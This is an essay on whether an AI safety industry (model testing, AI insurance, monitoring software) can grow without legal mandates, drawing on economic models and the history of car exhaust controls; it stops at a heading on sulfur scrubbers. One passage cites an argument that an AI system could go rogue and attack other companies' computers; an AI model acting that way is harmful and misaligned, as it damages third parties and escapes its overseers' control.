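# Can a commercial AI safety industry exist without regulators mandating demand?

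## Why anyone buys a safety product, and what counts as a mandate

A safety product is a good or service that people buy mainly to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include smoke alarms, fire sprinklers and the scrubbers that remove sulfur from power-plant smoke. Some buyers want to protect themselves, while others buy because the law requires it.

A similar industry is forming around artificial intelligence. Its companies sell independent tests of AI models, insurance against the damage AI can do, and software that monitors and restricts the AI systems a business uses. Most of their customers can still choose not to buy. If large demand depends on a law, anyone who funds or founds an AI safety company is betting that one will pass.

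The odds on that bet change. The market-research firm Gartner forecasts in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) that spending on AI governance will reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030, but its forecast relies on regulation spreading to 75% of the world's economies. Legislation can be delayed. The European Union had planned to apply its rules on "high-risk" AI, such as systems for recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026, but postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and lifts, according to *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), a briefing by the trade association ACT. In the United States, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives,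 including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.

In BlueDot's *AI Safety Needs Startups*, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes agree that markets price safety badly without regulation. But they argue that somebody should build safety products before governments mandate them, because governments can mandate safety once companies can buy it. Car exhaust controls, power-plant scrubbers, environmental consulting and fire protection all offer evidence on how far an industry can develop before regulation.

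### The buyer's calculation

Take a firm that can pay for a device to make some accident less likely. On money alone, it buys if

Δp × min(s × L, A) > c

Here Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of the accident, L is the size of the harm, and s is the share of that harm that the buyer bears directly or can be made to pay for. A is the buyer's assets, and c is the yearly cost of the device. The "min" takes the smaller of two numbers because the buyer can't lose more than it owns. The left-hand side is the loss that the device saves its buyer in an average year. A cautious buyer would pay somewhat more, because one ruinous loss is worse than the same total spread over many small losses.

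Suppose a fire would destroy $1 million of a factory owner's property, and a device cuts the yearly chance of that fire from 2% to 0.5%. The owner bears all the harm, so s is 1. If the owner has at least $1 million, the device is worth 1.5% of $1 million, or $15,000 a year. A seller who can supply it for $8,000 a year can sell it to the owner without a mandate.

Suppose a car owner can spend $10 a year on a device that prevents $100 a year of smog damage, spread evenly over a city of a million people. The damage is certain, so Δp is 1, but the owner bears only a millionth of it. The device therefore saves the owner a hundredth of a cent a year. The city as a whole gains more than the device costs, but a driver who counts only their own gain won't buy it. If all million people drove and fitted the device, each would spend $10 and avoid $100 of damage, but each would do better still by letting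 the others pay. Some drivers might buy it out of conscience, which the formula leaves out.

Smog is an external harm, meaning it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart 2018) gives the textbook case of a steelmaker that cuts costs by dumping waste in a nearby pond. The steel's customers have no particular reason to object.

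Weil (2026), a law professor, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that much of the harm from the most advanced AI systems falls on people other than their developers and users. Weil contrasts these systems with the electrical goods certified by UL, an American body. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn. An AI system that goes rogue and attacks another company's computers may do no damage to its own developer or user, so customers put little pressure on developers to make it safer. The argument is weaker for businesses that deploy AI, because they can lose their own data and money when it fails.

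### How to change the sum without requiring a purchase

Liability raises s. Suppose the factory fire would also burn down a neighbour's warehouse worth $2 million. If the owner never has to pay for the warehouse, the device is still worth only $15,000 a year to them. If a court would make them pay, their loss from a fire rises to $3 million and the device is worth $45,000 a year.

The device's value to the owner also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, the owner pays whenever the fire spreads, even with the device, but under a negligence rule, the owner pays only after failing to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the device as reasonable care, buying it eliminates the owner's entire expected bill for the warehouse, $40,000 a year. Under strict liability, a quarter of that bill would remain. So a product that counts as reasonable care can be worth more to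 its buyer than the damage it prevents.

All of this assumes that the owner can pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models injurers who cannot, who are called judgment-proof. An injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because someone else bears the rest. In the model, spending x on care leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that causes a loss of L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L, but a risk-neutral injurer whose total assets A are less than L minimises x + p(x) × A. Poorer injurers therefore take less care, and the poorest may take none. If the factory owner has total assets of $1.2 million, the device that was worth $45,000 a year is worth only $18,000.

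Shavell treated care as effort rather than money. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) points to later models in which care costs money and some judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, buy too much of it. They overspend because part of the money would otherwise go to victims after an accident. If care costs money in Shavell's model, a firm overspends only when its assets after paying for care exceed (1 − p) × L, where p is the chance of an accident and L is the harm. With a 2% chance of an accident, the firm would have to be able to cover more than 98% of the harm. A firm that could pay for only a tenth of the catastrophe it might cause still buys too little protection.

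Weil puts AI developers in that position for the worst cases, because the largest harms their systems might cause far exceed what the companies would be worth in liquidation. Even Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, which argues for backing safety start-ups for financial returns, leaves the gravest dangers to public investment and international cooperation.

Insurance lets an owner pay a yearly premium instead of bearing the risk of a rare disaster. For the owner's own building, a fair premium would be $20,000 without the device and $5,000 with it, so an insurer could offer up to $15,000 off to owners who install one, but it would have to check that they had. If it charges everyone the same, a fully insured owner saves nothing by buying the device and has less reason to buy it than an uninsured owner. Shavell expected insurers to reward physical devices, which they can inspect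 cheaply, and to struggle to reward conduct, such as how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant.

Insurers changed safety practices a good deal where they could check them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) credits them with promoting brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and with funding electrical standards and car crash ratings, all to reduce claims. Insurers also lobbied for airbag laws, so demand that begins with an insurer can end in a mandate. But LawAI points out elsewhere that a company has no reason to buy liability insurance if it never expects to pay for the harm it causes. A judgment-proof company, which has too few assets to pay full damages, also has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if an injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else.

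Customers can also write safety requirements into their contracts. Large enterprises now require their AI vendors to carry AI insurance, according to Dawson (2026) in *Covering AI*, though Dawson's employer, Armilla, sells that insurance. If a vendor earns $50,000 a year from such a customer, the whole $50,000 counts toward the benefit of buying the policy. That benefit doesn't depend on Δp, so the vendor would buy even if the policy did nothing for safety, and the purchase is only as useful as the terms the customer wrote.

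A government that buys AI can set terms in the same way, for instance by accepting only systems that an outsider has tested. It acts as a customer, and a vendor who dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* mentions buyers as one possible source of pressure on AI companies to open their systems to outside assurers, who test, audit or certify a system to show others that it is trustworthy. The pressure is stronger where the state is the main buyer, and for a firm with no other customers the terms are close to a legal requirement.

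### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

The formula assumes that the buyer knows Δp, which is often hard to know for safety products. A used car buyer usually discovers the car's faults within months, but a factory owner who has had no fire cannot easily tell whether the safety device prevented one or was never needed.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed what this kind of ignorance can do to a market. In a dollar version of its example, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they will pay only what the average car on offer is worth to them. At a price of $2,000, all the owners would sell, but the average car would be worth only $1,500 to a buyer. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only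 $1,125 to a buyer. At every lower price, too, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

Schneier (2007) described much the same pattern in computer security in *A Security Market for Lemons*, using encrypted USB sticks as an example. Two sticks can carry the same claim on the packaging when only one protects the data, and the honest maker has higher costs.

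The market need not collapse. In Akerlof's model, trade survives if the goods are worth more than twice as much to buyers as to sellers, so a safety product worth many times its cost can still sell when buyers know little about its quality. Akerlof also listed institutions that help, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, describes demand for independent assurance as currently low, but Partnership on AI expects it to grow as the quality of the assurers improves.

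A law that requires firms to buy audits does not by itself make the audits rigorous, because a firm that doesn't care about quality will look for a cheap and lenient auditor. Weil raises this objection to plans for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to certify AI developers. Most of these plans would have developers choose and pay the IVO that judges them.

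### Where a mandate begins

A mandate is a legal rule that requires a purchase, or that sets a standard which firms can in practice meet only by making one. For example, if only one kind of device gets a car under a legal limit on exhaust fumes, carmakers have to buy that device even though the rule doesn't name it. Legislators sometimes set a limit that no existing product can meet, so that firms will develop new ones. This is called a technology-forcing standard, although Ashford (1993), in *Understanding Technological Responses of Industrial Firms to Environmental Problems*, notes that people also use the term for rules that only spread technology already in use elsewhere.

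A purchase is voluntary if no law in force requires it, whatever the buyer's reason. Voluntary purchases can be ranked by how closely they are tied to the law.

| Why the buyer pays | Example | Does a law in force require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | An owner guards a factory against fire | No |
| A customer's terms | A vendor insures its AI to keep a client | No |
| An insurer's terms | An owner installs a device for a lower premium | No |
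| Liability | A firm buys an audit to show a court it took care | No, but the law sets the size of the threat |
| Anticipated regulation | A firm buys compliance software a year before the rule applies | Not yet |
| Mandate | A builder fits the alarms that the code demands | Yes |

Some arrangements fit two categories. Weil wants the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. That would mandate insurance, but demand for any monitoring tool the insurer then required would be insurance-driven. Connecticut's pilot scheme creates demand through liability, because certification by an approved IVO would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

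Whether a safety industry can exist without mandates depends on what counts as a mandate. Suppose that of $100 million in sales, $20 million come from self-protection, $30 million from liability and insurance, $25 million from anticipated regulation and $25 million from a mandate. The voluntary share is 75% if only the last category counts as mandated, but 20% if every sale that a legislature could eliminate does. It seems fairest to treat liability as voluntary demand, because the firm still chooses how to cut its risk, and to count anticipated regulation separately, because those sales have little reason to continue if the expected rule never comes.

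Anticipation of regulation can account for many safety purchases. Ashford cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found early scrutiny of a hazard often changes industry's behavior more than the formal rule does. Chemical companies began looking for substitutes for polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, before the United States regulated them. Most firms in the asbestos products industry substantially complied with the federal workplace rule years before it existed. Ashford adds that official concern does not reliably prompt action, because firms do nothing when regulation is too uncertain and only the minimum when it is too certain.

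American AI companies are in such a period now. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. OpenAI has endorsed one federal bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). A developer that hires an outside tester this year may be worried about harm or may be preparing for a mandate, and the purchase alone doesn't show which.

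### Four tests

Since invoices rarely give a reason, the split between mandated and voluntary demand has to come from indirect evidence. Four tests help.

Sales before a mandate show what people bought without being required to. If a market was close to zero before the law and large after it, that suggests the law created the demand. But some buyers act early because they expect a rule. With asbestos, treating every change before the rule as voluntary would have included changes that the coming rule had probably prompted. The count should stop when buyers began to take the prospect of a rule seriously, though that moment is hard to date.

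Comparing sales at the same time in places with and without a mandate gives a first estimate of what the mandate adds. If one town requires sprinklers in new hotels and its neighbour does not, the estimate is the difference between their sprinkler sales. That may be too high, because the town that passed the law may have had a terrible fire that would have led hotels to buy sprinklers anyway. The estimate may also be too low. Hart reports that multinational firms often build for the strictest market and expect the others to catch up, so a place with no rule can receive safer products because of rules elsewhere.

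Buying more than a mandate requires is a sign of demand that the mandate didn't create. If the code requires one smoke alarm per floor and many households put one in every bedroom, those households want alarms, but if nearly everyone stops at the minimum, the code is probably why they buy. Some firms exceed the requirement because they expect it to tighten, so their extra spending counts as a response to anticipated regulation.

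The last test is whether buyers still want the product when someone weakens or evades the mandate. Legislatures can overrule or defund an agency, and courts can overturn its decisions. Regulators also retreat. Hart describes how California had to scale back its 1990 rule on zero-emission cars when carmakers could not produce them at a reasonable price. Buyers who drop the product once a rule loosens, or who install it and switch it off, were paying for compliance. If they keep ordering it, there is demand for the product without the mandate. New orders are a better guide than equipment in use, because an installed device costs little to keep.

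The EU's postponement is a current example. ACT describes the compliance clock as "reset, not removed", so between August 2026 and December 2027 European firms can buy AI governance software for a rule that does not yet bind them and whose date may change again. A sharp fall in orders would be good evidence that firms had been buying because of the rule. Steady orders would be less conclusive, since careful firms might be preparing early.

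## Car exhaust controls

Car exhaust is the closest real case to the smog example above, which implies that almost nobody buys exhaust controls until a law requires them. American drivers mostly did not buy them until then. But for much of the 1950s and 1960s, carmakers had also agreed not to compete over the devices, so either drivers' reluctance to buy or the carmakers' agreement could explain the lack of a market.

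### Buyers who breathed their own exhaust

Around 1950 Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer who had made a fortune from a new way of refining oil, became worried about car exhaust and founded Oxy-Catalyst to clean it, according to the Science History Institute's *Eugene Houdry*. His device was a metal casing lined with a catalyst, usually platinum, which helped carbon monoxide and unburned fuel combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. But refiners at the time added lead to gasoline to improve performance, and the lead coated the platinum until the exhaust could no longer reach it. Houdry turned from cars to indoor forklifts and factory chimneys, according to Distillations' *Clean Machine* (2015).

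Chimney owners could save money by using the device. Enamelstrip, a company in Allentown, Pennsylvania, baked enamel onto metal, and its neighbours were seeking an injunction against the smell. According to Time's *End of Smog?*, the company put Houdry's units in its chimneys for $16,000. The units burned the fumes, and the company fed the heat back into its furnace. Its gas bill fell from $3,000 a month to $300, enough to repay the cost within six months. The neighbours' complaint may have prompted the purchase, but the units would have saved Enamelstrip money even without it.

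The U.S. Navy wanted to remove carbon monoxide from forklift exhaust because its forklifts worked inside ships' holds. Its supply researchers bought 18 of Houdry's mufflers, and its *Interim Report on the Installation of Carbon Monoxide Eliminator Mufflers* (1952) mostly describes their problems. The mufflers needed unleaded "white" gasoline, which the Norfolk depot kept in drums at a separate fuelling point, so drivers used other trucks when they could. Mountings cracked, and some casings glowed dull red. The first alarms, which were meant to cut the engine if the catalyst stayed cold, soon broke. Safety engineers feared that an unreliable muffler would increase the danger because people would trust it. The Navy judged the mufflers unsatisfactory but recommended more development because the fumes were still a problem.

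Other suppliers kept working on exhaust controls. By September 1969 Engelhard, an American precious-metals company, was producing a catalytic purifier, the PTX, for engines that ran on unleaded petrol, diesel or bottled gas (Commercial Motor, *Exhaust purifier*, 1969). Two Engelhard employees later described the PTX's use in lift trucks, mining equipment and floor sweepers (Jagel and Lehmann, *Application of Catalytic Converters for Exhaust Emission Control of Gaseous and Liquid Fueled Engines*, 1973).

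Exhaust catalysts had paying customers well before any carmaker used one. These customers ran engines in enclosed places, where their own workers breathed the fumes. Workplace safety rules may account for some of the sales. *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* (Tao, Garnsey and colleagues, 2009) reports that when Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals company, set up a catalyst research group in 1962, sceptics there thought its industrial products would only ever fill a niche.

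### California's two-device trigger

Los Angeles officials wanted exhaust controls on ordinary cars, and in 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a county supervisor, asked the county's lawyer whether the county could require them. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a chronology of early emissions law, quotes the reply that a requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market. But a supplier had little reason to perfect a device that no law required and few drivers would buy.

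Six years later, in April 1959, Governor Pat Brown signed a law that ordered health officials to set limits for car exhaust, and in November he warned the carmakers to "get ready". The same month their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), announced that by January 1961 its members would voluntarily fit positive crankcase ventilation to new cars sold in California. In any engine, some of the fuel mixture leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing beneath them, and most cars of the time let it escape into the air. Positive crankcase ventilation drew it back into the engine to burn. The system would add about $10 to the price of a car, and some taxis, trucks and military vehicles already had it.

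The announcement came just days before a hearing at which health officials would present their exhaust limits. In a memo, Wallace Berry, the research director of American Motors, wrote that the announcement was meant to "possibly slow down any regulatory action on this matter" and to deter Brown from calling a special session of the legislature. A federal grand jury later obtained the memo. The carmakers had also chosen a source of emissions that was cheap to control. General Motors (GM) engineers estimated that the crankcase gave off 40% of a car's hydrocarbons (unburned fuel), while the head of the nonprofit Air Pollution Foundation estimated its share of smog-forming emissions at about 10%.

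No law required the new system, but the carmakers offered it to avoid one, so it counts as a case of anticipated regulation. They did the same nationally two years later. In August 1961 Abraham Ribicoff, the federal health secretary, said he would ask for legislation unless they agreed by January to fit crankcase ventilation to all new vehicles by the 1964 model year. They agreed in December.

California did not turn out as Berry had hoped. Brown called the session and signed the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Act in April 1960. The act created a board to certify devices, and the exhaust limits would take effect only after the board had approved two. One year after the second approval, the state would refuse to register most new cars without a certified device. The limits required exhaust to contain 80% less hydrocarbon and 60% less carbon monoxide than that of an uncontrolled car.

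This two-device trigger answered the county lawyer's objection, because nothing would become compulsory until somebody could supply it. It also gave inventors outside the car industry a reason to develop devices, since approval of those devices would create the market. Four partnerships applied between February and September 1961, according to the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Resolutions Index*. Three offered catalytic converters: Universal Oil Products with Arvin Industries, W.R. Grace with Norris Thermador, and American Cyanamid with Walker Manufacturing. American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy offered an afterburner, which burns the fumes at very high temperatures without a catalyst. In its *Final Report* (1961), the Air Pollution Foundation takes some credit both for getting private companies to develop exhaust devices and for persuading legislators to pass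 the law.

The trigger gave carmakers a reason to have nothing ready, because a carmaker that brought the board a good device would help set a compliance deadline for the whole industry, itself included. In January 1964, when carmakers expected the board to approve two devices soon, an AMA committee resolved that members should "adopt the goal" of delaying compliance until the 1967 models. In March the committee's secretary advised avoiding the subject for a month or two, because the problem would tend to "go away" if nobody stirred up discussion.

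On 17 June 1964 the board approved all four independent devices, and new cars would need controls from the 1966 model year. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* gave the makers' estimates of the installed price as £18 to £43, or about $50 to $120 at the time. By August the four big carmakers had concluded that they could meet the 1966 date after all, using their own equipment.

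None of the carmakers put an independent company's device on a new car. GM, Ford and American Motors pumped extra air into the exhaust to burn off the fumes, while Chrysler adjusted the fuel mixture and the timing of the spark. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, found that Chrysler's system cost less than the independents' devices and that the other carmakers' systems cost the same as those devices. The law limited fumes, and the carmakers could meet that limit without buying from the independents.

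The carmakers could meet the limit, at least in the certification tests. In November 1966 the Los Angeles County pollution agency reported on state tests of 532 cars from that model year with exhaust controls, and more than half exceeded at least one of the limits. The carmakers blamed poor maintenance. By then the independents had spent millions of dollars on devices that no carmaker wanted. In July 1967 the state health department wrote that the rejection of these devices "has removed much of the stimulus for further device development" by the carmakers as well.

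Ford's handling of crankcase ventilation is good evidence of how little the carmakers valued controls for their own sake. During the 1964 model year and into 1965, Ford dropped the system and went back to a tube that vented the fumes to the road, except on the Thunderbird, the Lincoln Continental and cars bound for states, such as California, that required the system by law. Cost may not have been the only reason, because the early valves clogged and caused maintenance trouble. Ford put the system back on every model in March 1965, with a better valve and before any federal rule was in force. But Colorado had already asked for the system on 1966 models, and a Senate subcommittee had questioned the carmakers about national controls the previous summer.

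### The "smog conspiracy" suit

On a rival account of these years, some people would have bought cleaner cars, but the carmakers agreed not to sell them. There is documentary evidence for the agreement. In 1955 the members of the AMA signed a cross-licence to use each other's emission-control patents royalty-free. This helped good devices spread, but it also meant that no carmaker could profit by keeping one to itself. In January 1958 an AMA committee endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any smog device, so that no company would gain "competitive publicity advantages". Chrysler and GM felt that Ford had just gained such an advantage by publicising its work on catalysts. Carmakers would hardly have worried about each other's publicity unless they thought some buyers or politicians were paying attention.

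Chrysler tested the agreement. By March 1962 its engineers had decided they could meet California's exhaust limits with engine adjustments, which they named the Cleaner Air Package. The package was fairly cheap, though it needed more frequent tune-ups. Other AMA members objected when Chrysler lent prototypes to Los Angeles County, and again in November when it announced a trial on production cars. From May 1963 Chrysler put the package on 1,000 cars and offered them to selected Californians for evaluation.

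In January 1964 Los Angeles County declared that it would not buy Chryslers without the package for its 4,000-vehicle fleet. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers", and Ford soon fitted exhaust controls to some of the cars it sold to county agencies. No law yet required the controls, but one large customer with a firm preference had achieved more in a few weeks than Hahn had in a decade of writing to the carmakers' presidents.

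But that customer was a government, and an unusual one. Los Angeles County had about three million registered cars and trucks, so cleaning up 4,000 of them would hardly have changed the air. The order makes more sense as a way to pressure the carmakers, and the same officials were pressing for stricter rules. A private taxi company was not responsible for everyone's air and had little chance of changing the industry.

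After a grand jury investigation, the federal government sued the carmakers and the AMA in January 1969, accusing them of conspiring to hold back emission controls until agreed dates and to delay exhaust devices in California. In September the government accepted a settlement that ended the cross-licence. The companies promised to make no more such agreements but admitted nothing. Los Angeles County, which had just brought its own $100 million suit, was furious. The judge approved the deal in October and sealed the grand jury's records. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept the ban on agreements to delay devices for five more years. It states that the case had reached judgment without a trial or any finding of fact.

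No court ever decided whether there had been a conspiracy, but the minutes and memos leave little doubt that the carmakers coordinated. It is less clear what their coordination suppressed. The 1964 documents are about delaying a mandate, and Chrysler's package mattered partly because it was evidence that a mandate was feasible. The coordination probably did reduce sales to fleets like the county's. It seems much less likely that it prevented a mass market among private drivers, because a driver in Los Angeles would have gained little from a cleaner car whether or not the carmakers competed. The lead in gasoline would also have ruined Houdry's catalyst either way. The settlement might have allowed a direct test of the effect of competition, but Congress changed the law fourteen months later.

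### The 1970 Clean Air Act

By then the public had little trust left in the carmakers. Tao and colleagues attribute the strictness of the new law to President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie trying to outdo each other. Muskie first proposed limits that existing technology could meet. Nixon then proposed tighter limits for 1975, with a 90% cut as a research goal for 1980, and Muskie responded by demanding the 90% cut in the 1975 models. The Clean Air Act, which became law on 31 December 1970, included Muskie's 1975 deadline.

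Dexter gives the limits in grams per mile:

| Limit or test result | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal limit, 1970–71 models | 4.1 | 34 | None |
| 1970 Act, for 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1970 Act, for 1976 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975 models after the suspension | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California, 1977 models | 0.41 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

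The standard was technology-forcing, since no carmaker knew how to meet it. Carmakers needed two and a half to seven years to develop and launch a vehicle even with familiar technology, and Congress had given them about three and a half. The Act let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant one extra year to companies that had tried in good faith and failed.

Tao and colleagues liken the carmakers' position under that clause to a prisoner's dilemma. If none of them could comply, the government would probably have to excuse them all, because it could hardly close down the American car industry. If one could comply, the rest could not count on being excused. A catalyst maker, by contrast, would have a market only if the EPA enforced the limits, so it had every reason to prove that they were achievable.

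The independents had been in much the same position in 1964, except that California's limits were loose enough then to meet with engine adjustments, and hardly anyone could meet the 1975 limits that way. The new regime also dealt with the problem that had defeated Houdry, which was that catalysts needed lead-free fuel. The move to catalysts forced refiners to supply it, which no catalyst company could have arranged by itself, and drivers could buy unleaded gasoline widely by 1975.

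Johnson Matthey had stayed out of the California contest and watched the independents lose. In early 1971, after the Act had passed and with lead on its way out of gasoline, its board approved a plan to start full production of car catalysts within three years. It relied on partners for work it couldn't do itself. Ricardo, a British engineering consultancy, supplied engines and testing. Corning, the American glassmaker, worked out how to extrude a ceramic honeycomb that could survive inside an exhaust pipe. Johnson Matthey coated the honeycomb's channels with alumina and then with platinum and a little rhodium, which gave the exhaust a large surface to react on. Britain offered no comparable market, because its carmakers resisted converters and its government didn't require them.

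In early 1972 GM, Ford, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo asked for the extra year. At public hearings that spring, the carmakers said nobody could yet mass-produce the technology. Johnson Matthey's American subsidiary presented results from tests with Ricardo that met the 1975 limits. Engelhard said it had driven a converter 25,000 miles within the limits and saw no reason it would not last the 50,000 miles the law required. Later that year it announced that the converter had reached 50,000.

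Ford, which was developing the converter with Engelhard, objected that Engelhard had used special lead-free fuel and ash-free oil that drivers could not buy in 1975, and had not followed the official driving cycle. These were fair points, and Engelhard had as much reason to exaggerate as a carmaker did, because it had a converter to sell. But the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, now had testimony from a converter maker as well as from carmakers, and he refused the extension. Engelhard may have lost business for speaking up. Its officials told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier to punish it for contradicting Chrysler's position. Chrysler said it switched for economic reasons.

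The carmakers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court told the EPA to hold new hearings. On 11 April the EPA suspended the 1975 limits for a year. The delay could have sent the carmakers back to engine adjustments, as in 1964. But the EPA's interim limits were strict enough to push carmakers towards converters for most cars, especially in California, which could set tighter limits than the rest of the country.

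Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. GM opposed the freeze, telling Congress that its converters were ready for the 1975 models and that, at $150 each, they would pay for themselves in fuel savings. GM had also spent about $215 million on converters, by one observer's estimate. *Business Week* reported in 1973 that GM planned to use them on some 1975 cars even if Congress froze the limits.

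The fuel saving in that plan depended on there being exhaust limits, so the plan doesn't show voluntary demand. Engineers had to detune an engine to clean up its exhaust unless it had a converter, which let them tune for economy and leave the exhaust to the catalyst. Without limits, a converter would have saved GM no fuel, because its engineers could have tuned for economy anyway.

### The converter industry

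Congress kept the interim limits, and the industry began production almost at once. GM put converters on all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have passed without them. Chrysler fitted them to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to a third. The law did not require converters. In December 1972, the EPA had certified a Honda engine that met the Act's original 1975 limits without one. Converters won most of the market because they were the most practical way to comply.

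Engelhard supplied Ford, GM and six foreign carmakers, Universal Oil Products supplied Chrysler, and Johnson Matthey's subsidiary shared the Ford contract. Converters added about $110 to the price of a car, or $110 million per million cars, and the catalyst makers received part of that. Johnson Matthey made more than 450 million car catalysts between 1974 and 2003, or about 15 million a year. Its 2006 revenue of over £4.5 billion also included its precious-metals and chemicals businesses. Tao and colleagues rely heavily on interviews with Gary Acres, who led Johnson Matthey's research, and put the company at the centre of the story. Dexter, writing in 1979, gave Engelhard the larger role.

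The 1975 converters did not control nitrogen oxides, the third pollutant in the Act. Removing carbon monoxide and unburned fuel requires adding oxygen to them, while removing nitrogen oxides requires taking oxygen away. A catalyst of platinum and rhodium can do both at once, but only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the catalyst stops removing nitrogen oxides, and with less, it stops removing the other two. Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way converter in 1973, but at first nobody could keep an engine that close to the required ratio.

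Volvo, Saab, Engelhard and the German parts maker Bosch solved this with a sensor that measured the oxygen in the exhaust and a small computer that corrected the fuel supply as the car ran. In June 1976 the California Air Resources Board, which enforced the state's limits, published tests of Volvos with the new system. The cars beat the toughest limits in the 1970 Act, which American carmakers were then fighting as impossible, and used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos on sale in the other 49 states. In early 1975, a GM vice president had called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". GM later decided to fit the converters to all its American cars, starting with the 1981 models.

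The Volvos were much cleaner than California required, which could point to some voluntary demand. Rising Swedish wages and a stronger krona were hurting Volvo's and Saab's American sales, and both companies turned to innovation to defend their market share. But they also had reason to expect tighter rules, since the Act's original limits were due to apply to 1978 models. And although they could advertise better fuel economy, they first sold the new cars where limits were strictest. Volvo started in California, where it planned to sell 10,000, and Saab started on the West Coast and in high-altitude areas, where it hoped to sell 4,000.

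Regulators never enforced the Act's original schedule because the EPA and Congress kept postponing it. In 1977, Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1. A supplier that relied on the exact dates in the 1970 law would have been wrong several times, but suppliers still did well because most cars needed a catalyst to meet the limits that remained after each postponement.

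### What owners did with the choice

In 1970 GM announced an exhaust control kit for cars made before 1968, which let drivers show whether they would buy controls voluntarily. Dealers sold it for $9.05 plus labour. The Harvard Crimson's *Is it a Kandy-Kolored Streamline Baby Or a Safe, Non-Polluting Motor Vehicle?* printed a GM speaker's account of it. The kit changed the engine's spark timing, and GM claimed cuts of about 50% in hydrocarbons, 35% in carbon monoxide and 30% in nitrogen oxides. *Exhaust Emission Control for Used Cars* (Niepoth, Ransom and Currie, 1971) reported average cuts of 53%, 33% and 31% from a very similar package on 194 used cars.

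It is unclear how many drivers bought it. But California made retrofits compulsory for some used cars. *California Retrofit Emission Control Program*, a technical paper reposted online in 2021, describes two such schemes, one for 1955–1965 cars with no exhaust controls and the other for 1966–1970 cars that lacked controls on nitrogen oxides.

Requiring the devices also caused problems. In December 1964 the state sent drivers a confusing pink notice about fitting crankcase devices to used cars, and asked for an affidavit under penalty of perjury. The backlash was so strong that Brown and the legislature limited the requirement to cars that were changing owners. The reaction suggests that few drivers were eager to buy the device, but it doesn't prove that they objected to it, because part of the anger was about the paperwork.

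Some owners of modern diesel pickups even pay to have their emissions controls removed. This usually involves installing software that overrides the engine's computer and replacing the filters and catalysts with hollow pipes. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 heavier pickups in about a decade, or roughly 15% of all such trucks certified with them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides, about a ton each.

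The estimate comes from the sales records of 26 companies the agency had investigated, and it counts each piece of removal software sold as one altered truck. It leaves out sellers the agency hadn't investigated and owners who changed the software but kept the hardware, so the true rate of tampering could well be higher. The agency chose these trucks because tampering seemed especially common among them, so the 15% can't be assumed to hold for ordinary cars. A single company, Rudy's, made, sold or fitted more than 250,000 parts for removing diesel controls between 2014 and 2019, according to the EPA.

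Owners removed their controls to save the cost and time of maintaining them, to get more power or better fuel economy, or to customise the truck. Federal law forbids this, and an individual could face a penalty of up to $4,819. The other 85% were not necessarily content with their controls. They may have feared the penalty or not wanted to pay for the removal. Some may have valued cleaner air, but owners who did nothing would also have kept the equipment the law required.

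## Sulfur scrubbers for power plants

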